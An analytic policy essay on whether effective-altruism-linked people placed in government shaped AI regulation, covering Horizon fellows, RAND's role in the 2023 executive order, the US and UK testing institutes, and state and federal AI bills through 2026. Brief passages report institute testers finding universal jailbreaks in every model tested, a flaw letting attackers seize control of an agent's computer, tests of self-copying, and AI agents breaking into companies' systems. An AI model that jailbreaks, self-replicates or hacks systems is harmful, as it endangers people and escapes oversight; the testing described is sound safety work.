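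Several ethics specialists objected to the arrangement. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, thought fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. He thought paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the leading AI companies.

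Open Philanthropy did have ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz said any profit from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. That commitment removes the motive of personal gain, but a rule that helped Anthropic could still give his foundation more money to spend on its causes.

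Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not steer fellows to particular offices and did not select for belief in long-term AI risks. However, Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 recruitment document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's later description of the fellowship left this out. Recruitment can also favour one kind of applicant without any screening, and an effective altruism website still advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the heading of global catastrophic risks.

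If Zwetsloot is right about how fellows are selected, the fellowship is less of a takeover than critics suspect, but also a poor test of the argument for placing effective altruists in government. A Horizon fellow who improves a bill may have done so because she knows about computers, regardless of her views on extinction risk. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views and that some were sceptical of effective altruism.

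The Washington Examiner's article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, gives the most specific examples of what fellows worked on. One supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

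The timing fits, but Banks had other reasons to write such a bill. His office had already worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China, and many people in Washington with no link to Horizon favour chip restrictions. He might have introduced much the same bill with a different aide. Horizon had by then placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, so it is hard to call the programme partisan.

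The work of TechCongress fellows suggests what a more ordinary replacement for a safety-minded staffer might do. TechCongress is an older fellowship that places technologists in Congress and has no special focus on catastrophic risk. It had placed 140 people by early 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One fellow, Victoria Houed, hoped to work on consumer protection, but in 2020 she worked in the Speaker's office on broadband for neglected areas and helped write an antitrust report. She learned that seniority, leadership posts and committee seats matter more in Congress than good ideas. Another fellow, Lars Erik Schonander, helped the Senate Small Business Committee prepare to renew a programme that funds small firms' research.

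Both did substantial work on their offices' priorities. If that is typical, a Horizon fellow's concern about catastrophe matters mainly when the member of Congress she works for is already dealing with the subject. She may have her largest effect later, if she stays in policy work. About two-thirds of TechCongress fellows moved into public service or nonprofit work, and Houed went on to shape AI policy at the Commerce Department.

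### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, made developers of the most powerful AI models report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. Until Commerce set a permanent definition, this applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common approximation shows how big such a model would be:

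**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, at about a fifth of that, so the rule was aimed at future models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

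Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity, both to spend as Matheny saw fit. Also in April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, emailed colleagues outside RAND a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked his colleagues to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said he had asked for discretion because the plan wasn't finished. It also said its rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions.

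Five days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told RAND's staff that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. That December, Politico reported, citing a recording of the meeting and an unnamed AI researcher, that RAND had played a key part in drafting the order, including the reporting requirements.

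This is better evidence of influence than exists for any Horizon fellow, but it doesn't show what the order would have contained without RAND. The White House had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies that July, and its AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, had come from CSET, so Biden would almost certainly have signed some order anyway. RAND probably contributed to the technical detail of the reporting rule. The order required reports rather than the licences Alstott had proposed, so either his ideas lost support or others involved wanted weaker rules.

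President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had lasted 448 days. Commerce had begun to collect information from developers and had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalised the rule.

The formula for a post uses a fixed value, *V*, for a rule, but a rule that ends early is worth less. Suppose the starting value of 1,000 is for a rule that lasts ten years and does equal good in each. A rule that lasts 448 days delivers about 12% of that, or 123, so the post is worth 0.1 × 0.02 × 123 − 0.5, or about −0.25, instead of +1.5. If the dangerous models arrive only after the rule has ended, the post is worth even less.

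The order is no longer in force, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold may be the most durable part of the order, though Dean Ball expects thresholds based on computing power to become outdated.

### Paul Christiano and the US testing body

In November 2023 the Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets measurement standards. In April 2024 it named Paul Christiano, who had well-known ties to effective altruism, as the institute's head of AI safety. At OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

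The technology news site VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported in March 2024 that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign if he got the job, because they thought those ties could damage the agency's objectivity. The Commerce Department appointed him anyway, and no mass resignation became public. Even if the story exaggerated the threat, it shows one way that *b*, the added chance of a backlash, can rise before a person has done anything in a post.

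Christiano was probably hard to replace. Few people had designed tests for dangerous abilities in advanced models, and most of them worked for AI companies or small nonprofits. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before release. By the end of the year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested one model from each company. The companies had already promised to accept outside testing, so another technical head could probably have secured the same access. Christiano is more likely to have influenced which tests the institute ran, but there is little public information about who made those choices.

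The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the title. Its testing continued. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. This was a small, concrete result that needed no new law. The center's scientists also examine whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

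CAISI's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but he was gone within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had in effect blacklisted the company after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from unnamed sources, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

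By all accounts, he lost the job almost immediately, and most attribute this to his connection to Anthropic. None attribute it to effective altruism. An official who had never heard of the movement could have objected to putting a former Anthropic employee in charge of testing the company's products while it was in an open dispute with the government.

His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The same month, the White House left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

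By November the body had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared that political appointees would soften the center's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Its budget is $10 million a year.

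Unlike the executive order, the center has outlasted its first leaders and the presidency of the man who created it. But in August, Congress was asking why its public reports had stopped. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the center's tests still lead companies to fix anything, or whether its staff could object if the White House ignored a bad result.

### Britain's taskforce and institute

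Britain gave safety-minded researchers more money and more freedom over hiring. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run a new taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million in initial funding. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times urging developers to slow what he called the race to "God-like AI". He agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies building the most general AI models.

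The taskforce, which the government renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, recruited from universities, AI companies and safety nonprofits. Its advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and safety-minded researchers such as Christiano and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In November 2023, at the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and became its chief scientist. Jade Leung, who had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and then at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer and, in 2025, also the prime minister's AI adviser.

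Politico claimed in October 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Safety-minded people did hold many of the important technical jobs. But "regulate" is misleading, because the institute tests models by agreement and has no power to make a company submit a model or delay a release. The people who set it up included an investor, intelligence officials and a prime minister who wanted Britain to lead on the subject, so effective altruists were one group among several.

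Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* notes that the institute pays technical staff more than normal civil service rules allow, which is one reason it could hire them from AI companies. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart. *d1 − d0* is hard to apply here because much of what the institute's founders changed was who else the government could hire. An ordinary civil servant in Hogarth's job might have commissioned reports from consultants instead of building a laboratory.

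By the end of 2025 the institute said it had tested more than 30 advanced models. Among other things, its testers look for "universal jailbreaks", ways of wording a request that get past a model's safeguards on almost any forbidden subject. They found one in every system they tested, but for biological misuse, the time an expert needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two models released about six months apart. OpenAI has said that the institute sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards, and that some led to fixes.

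These results are useful and fairly well documented. The companies' own testers and the private ones they hire would have found some of the same weaknesses. A government institute can add knowledge from security agencies and has no contract to lose if a company dislikes its findings, though it can lose access. The published work shows that developers made models harder to misuse after an outside body pointed out weaknesses, but none of it shows that a fix prevented an attack.

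The Labour government kept the institute it inherited, but in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Supporters of its work on weapons and cyberattacks could see that as a gain in focus, but it looked like confirmation to critics who had warned that catastrophic risk would crowd out present harms. Both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name but kept much of the testing, which suggests that they valued it for national security reasons that have little to do with effective altruism.

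### David Sacks, Dean Ball and an engineer who resigned

People with very different views entered the US government too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's AI and crypto czar in January 2025. That October he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Unlike almost all of the fellows, he had direct access to the president. He sold many of his investments but stayed at his firm under White House ethics waivers, so Stretton's objection about Horizon applied at least as strongly to him.

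Sacks is also hard to credit with results. In July 2024, months before Sacks had a post, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump would have revoked it whoever advised him. Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan stepped down in 2026. That July, as an outside adviser, Sacks argued against banning Chinese AI models and said the proposal mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that officials who feared such restrictions would stifle innovation had by then defeated several of them. Sacks may have strengthened their position, but they also had their own reasons for opposing the restrictions.

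Dean Ball, an opponent of most AI regulation, worked in the White House for only about four months in 2025. The AI Action Plan he helped write gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, which safety-minded people had wanted for years. Ball wasn't solely responsible, since the Commerce Secretary had decided the month before to keep the center. Still, the example counts against the view that only effective altruists would have protected the testing of dangerous abilities, and people who hold that view may be underestimating *d0*.

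Someone outside government may have had more effect in 2026 than any of these officials. In September a little-known Anthropic employee resigned and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. The Associated Press notes that Trump made a series of policy changes afterwards, including creating a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The employee doesn't deserve all the credit, because the resignation came soon after news that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and leading AI executives were calling for caution in the same weeks. Still, a well-timed resignation outside government can get more attention from a president than a mid-level official can, which is relevant to anyone considering spending years reaching such a post.

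### Moving between government and AI companies

Some of these people have worked both for governments and for the companies those governments test. Matheny and Christiano served as trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. RAND said Matheny had no financial interest in the company. He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left when he joined the US institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, as did Chhabra, the former CSET researcher.

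Officials' moves to AI companies are hard to avoid when so few people understand the technology. Companies pay far more than Congress can, and few other employers need the skills of an official who has spent two years testing models. Even an official who isn't corrupt may describe Anthropic's test results a little more gently if she expects to apply there next year than she would those of a company she would never join.

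The moves also cause political problems. Anthropic's hiring of Biden officials gave its opponents, including Sacks, a reason to call it partisan. The study of lobbyists whose senators left office suggests that those officials lost some of their value to a company when the Biden administration ended. In 2026, Burns apparently lost a government post because of his experience at Anthropic, which also qualified him for it. His case suggests that for people who follow 80,000 Hours' old advice to start at a leading AI company, the chance of moving into government later depends on which company they choose and who is president when they want to leave.

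A rule against hiring from AI companies would exclude many of the best testers. A narrower rule could require officials to sell their shares, as Hogarth agreed to do, keep them out of tests of a former employer's models, and make them wait before returning to the industry. None of these measures would have saved Burns if the White House simply regarded Anthropic as an enemy.

### Fellowships at the end of 2026

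The Horizon Institute for Public Service was still growing when the administration's dispute with Anthropic began. In a job advertisement that closed in February 2026, it said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, including some in the White House and several federal agencies, and was training and placing 35 more that year. In July, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised the 2027 fellowship to students and listed federal agencies among the possible hosts. According to a notice at Rutgers, the fellowship offered one to two years of funding.

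fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) describes another route into federal offices, for people who already have experience in AI, cybersecurity or policy. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 new fellows across the House and Senate. Other programmes with similar names don't place people in government. Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) announces a group chosen from 3,700 applicants to develop policy proposals, and GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) covers research projects.

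| Programme | What fellows do | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Work in agencies, Congress or think tanks | Applications for 2027 closed on 30 August 2026 |
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship | Spend a year in a federal office | Applications closed on 22 July 2026 |
| TechCongress | Work in a congressional office or committee | 15 fellows in 2026 |
| Federation of American Scientists | Develop AI safety policy proposals | Group announced in October 2026 |
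| GovAI DC Summer Fellowship | Carry out a research project | Ran from June to August 2026 |
| Conservative AI Policy Fellowship | Take training alongside an existing job in Congress or the administration | Running in 2026 |

The last programme is run by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Its AI director, Samuel Hammond, told Transformer that technical talent was especially scarce on the right, and that congressional staff came to him knowing only that their boss wanted to do something on AI. An effective altruist who takes a junior job in a Republican office therefore has more competition than in 2022, but still not much.

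As of early December 2026, there is no known case of the administration barring or removing a fellow from any of these programmes. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an agency can turn down a fellow without telling anyone, and an advertisement describes where a programme hopes to place people, not where they end up. The Defense Department has hosted Horizon fellows, and the Defense Secretary and a Pentagon under secretary were among the officials who attacked effective altruism in September (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

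Fellows who start in 2027 will probably find it easier to get a placement in Congress than in an agency that reports to Trump. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and in November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation that plans to help write bills.

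## Whether governments intervened in AI anyway

The first premise is that Congress and other governments would be writing AI rules even if no safety-minded fellow had worked for them. By the end of 2026 there were enough laws, orders and failed bills to check this. Governments did intervene in AI, but safety advocates backed most of the binding rules on frontier models. The measures that governments took for other reasons were mostly voluntary or dealt with something other than frontier models.

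### A forecast from 2023

In late 2023 an effective altruist predicted on the EA Forum that the United States would probably regulate AI substantially by default. Many earlier stories about AI catastrophe assumed that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. The forecaster instead expected AI to improve visibly over several years, people to become frightened as it did, and officials to take advice from well-informed experts. The forecaster estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would, before 2035, adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

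If that was right, effective altruists could worry less about whether governments regulated AI and more about how well they did it. As a warning, the forecaster cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, in which Congress outlawed breaking digital locks, even by people who infringed no copyright. Some critics think the law discouraged research on computer security.

The forecast relied on the events of 2023, including Biden's executive order, the British summit, a public statement on extinction risk and an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models. Because of their timing, the forecaster thought the new language models had prompted these events, rather than a special push by effective altruists. But the timing fits both explanations, because ChatGPT also gave advocates an audience. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit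 that works on catastrophic risks, organised the letter, and RAND probably contributed to the order. So these events show that people listened to advocates in 2023, which is weak evidence of what governments would have done without them.

Two years later the forecast looked much too confident. Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the summit series that began in Britain as the AI Safety Summit had become the AI Action Summit in Paris. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, gave advocates three options: persuade more people that the risks matter, find measures that also serve a goal governments already have, or prepare proposals for the next time interest rises. She insisted that measures of the second kind must really serve the government's goal. She also suggested that a startling new capability or a public failure might revive interest, and one of these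 did so within months.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union came closest to regulating AI without prompting from effective altruists. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, mainly to protect consumers and fundamental rights. The proposal regulated AI by use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

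The final version of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the usual American threshold, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission's powers to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or make them withdraw a model, were due to start a year later.

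The Future of Life Institute had lobbied since 2021 for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, and ChatGPT made their omission obvious to others. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on these models with self-regulation, partly to protect their own AI companies, but failed. Europe would clearly have passed an AI law without safety advocates. After ChatGPT, it would probably have put some duties on general-purpose models too, since many members of the European Parliament cared about copyright and consumer protection. The advocates have a better claim to credit for the extra duties on models that pose systemic risk. Safety researchers also helped write the code of practice that explains how to comply, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of its working groups.

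### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of a bill that safety advocates brought about. No disaster had prompted it when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its three co-sponsors. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it.

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless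 of whether they were used in risky settings.

Newsom then asked three people to lead a working group on frontier AI: Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment; and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders check the companies' claims. Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a much narrower bill, and he amended it to follow many of these recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

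The expert panel does not by itself explain why SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 had failed. The panel did not draft SB 53, and advocacy groups sponsored it, including two of the three that had sponsored SB 1047. SB 53 also contained no ban on risky releases and no compulsory audits, so companies had less to fight, and Anthropic endorsed it. By then AI had become more capable, which was part of the reason Dean Ball changed his mind.

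The panel probably mattered most as political cover. Newsom could sign a bill based on advice he had asked for, from a group that included a prominent critic of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. But there probably would have been no panel if advocates hadn't first got SB 1047 to his desk. The panel then helped turn their proposal into something he would accept. People who want less intervention could reasonably credit the panel with removing the worst parts of SB 1047, and people who want more could blame it for the same thing, although Newsom had already shown that he wouldn't sign the stronger version.

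### Other states

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, with support from safety groups. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The newsletter The Deep View relayed a report that Governor Hochul planned to replace the bill's text with that of California's SB 53. The law she signed that December was close to SB 53, though it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

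Illinois legislators went further in 2026 with SB 315, which, according to Transformer, adds audits of whether a company follows its own safety framework. Once California had a law to copy, legislators in the next state needed less persuading and had less drafting to do. The advocates who got SB 53 passed can claim some credit for the later laws, but someone who joined the effort in the third state probably made less difference than someone who joined in the first.

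In Utah, by contrast, a bill to regulate AI failed. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the proposal by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, if minors were likely to use their chatbots, publish a plan to protect them. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill did not pass the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and in December he told a panel that he would bring the bill back (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

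The White House has also opposed state AI regulation more generally, so some government intervention in AI is meant to stop other governments from regulating it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado replaced that act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

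### Children, jobs and China

Most AI legislation has little to do with catastrophe. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Very few of those laws dealt with frontier models. In October 2025, for instance, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, after reports that teenagers had killed themselves following long conversations with such chatbots. That law is hard to attribute to effective altruists.

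Concern for children also protected the frontier laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the moratorium had passed, SB 53 might never have taken effect. Safety groups had campaigned against the moratorium, but so had state attorneys general, child-safety groups and Republicans who wanted to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and many of these opponents weren't thinking about frontier models.

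Concern about jobs has so far led to more proposals than laws. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund for retraining workers, and he and the Republican senator Mike Rounds want a commission on how to help workers as AI changes the job market.

Rivalry with China explains the chip export controls, though CSET's researchers may have influenced their details. It still prompts new proposals. In November 2026, amid allegations that a major Nvidia customer had helped send restricted chips to China, the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. But the rivalry can also prevent intervention. When Trump postponed his own order on AI testing in May 2026, he said he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China.

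### Trump's order and the companies' accord

Trump signed that order on 2 June. It's better evidence for the first premise than anything from 2023, because his administration had come to office promising not to regulate AI.

The cause was Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and released only to selected partners. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett raised the idea of licensing AI models much as the government approves medicines.

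The order only sets up a voluntary arrangement, in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Classified tests of hacking ability determine which models this covers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. CSIS doubts that the order will change how companies behave, since most of the big developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

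Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argues that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond, whoever is in charge. Opponents of regulation had the friendliest administration they could hope for and direct access to the president, and they still lost. However, they nearly won when Trump called off the first signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk spoke to him. One source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026)). The White House chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director revived the order, with the early-access period cut from 90 days to 30.

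None of those three came to the subject through effective altruism. But the company that made Mythos had safety-minded founders and chose to publicise the model's dangers, and a different company might have said less. Its openness probably affected when the order came more than whether it came, since OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities that officials would have had to deal with anyway.

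The order also shows what can go wrong when a government acts in a hurry. It puts the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws and gives the agencies with most of the government's cybersecurity expertise only a consulting role. There may have been a good reason for this, since banks were an obvious target and the Treasury Secretary had taken the lead on Mythos. But an expert on the White House staff might have changed a detail like this without having to persuade the president to regulate AI.

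The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, had a different origin. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which relays a report by Semafor, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to the head of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives. The companies promised four layers of control:

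- technical controls on their models, including measures to stop them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team to check that these controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of it.

The accord names no common auditor and no standard way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. Those failures explain the timing, but the companies may also have hoped to head off a law. If so, people who had been campaigning for one contributed to the accord, though they wrote none of it. Both Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei called it only a start.

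### Congress before and after the midterms

Congress had passed no law on frontier safety by early December 2026, even though AI agents had been breaking into other companies' systems that summer. In September the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to get unanimous consent for a bill requiring companies to have a "kill switch" for their AI. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that any AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections, and probably in the short session after them. This is consistent with Kingdon's theory, because officials had a problem and several proposals but almost no time left on the calendar.

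The most serious federal bill came from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its budget, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. Those auditors would have judged both whether a developer followed its own plan and whether its precautions were adequate. In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose this restriction.

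In July they introduced a version called the FRONTIER Act. It would also require audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would stop states from adding their own duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting, but states could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

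One of the bill's stated aims is to replace a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The state laws that safety advocates had fought for in California and New York therefore gave businesses and Republicans a reason to want a federal law. Those campaigns probably helped put frontier safety before Congress, along with a preemption clause that many of the advocates dislike.

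The midterms changed the bargaining. Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and will arrive in January with his own plan for federal safety rules.

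A law is still far from certain. Fifty-six Democratic senators are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and 259 House members are 31 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto if everyone voted. Trahan's stronger bill therefore needs Republican votes just as she may be losing her Republican partner. Voters' interest in AI may also lead to laws that don't require anyone to test a model. Voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, and six days after the election the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy and other permits, which would also protect households from the costs of data centres' electricity.

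### What caused each measure

| Measure | Binds AI developers? | Who wrote or pushed it | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | EU institutions, with lobbying by safety groups | ChatGPT, with an AI law already under way |
| SB 1047, California | No, vetoed | Wiener, with a safety group among the sponsors | Advocates' concern about future models |
| SB 53, California | Yes | Wiener and advocacy groups, following a panel | The veto and the panel's report |
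| RAISE Act, New York | Yes, from January 2027 | Bores and Gounardes, with safety groups' support | Concern about future models |
| SB 315, Illinois | Legislature passed it in 2026 | Illinois legislators | Probably the earlier state laws |
| FRONTIER Act | Not yet, still a bill | Obernolte and Trahan | State laws and more capable models |
| Executive order, June 2026 | No, voluntary | White House and Treasury officials | Mythos |
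| Accord, September 2026 | No, voluntary | Meta and other companies | Hacking incidents and the threat of regulation |
| SB 243, California | Yes, for companion chatbots | State legislators | Teenagers' suicides |
| Chip export controls | No, they bind exporters | Biden officials, some from CSET | Rivalry with China |

Advocates played a large part in at least SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and a smaller one in the European rules. The order and the accord depended on them least, and neither legally binds developers. This pattern may mean that binding rules depend more on advocates, but advocates gather around any serious bill, so their presence doesn't prove that it would have failed without them.

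A government can regulate AI without safety advocates, and employing them doesn't guarantee that it will regulate frontier models. China has no effective altruists in influential posts as far as anyone knows, but since August 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the government, mainly to control what they say. Britain has had safety-minded people near the centre of government since 2023, and Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies making the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not published a bill.
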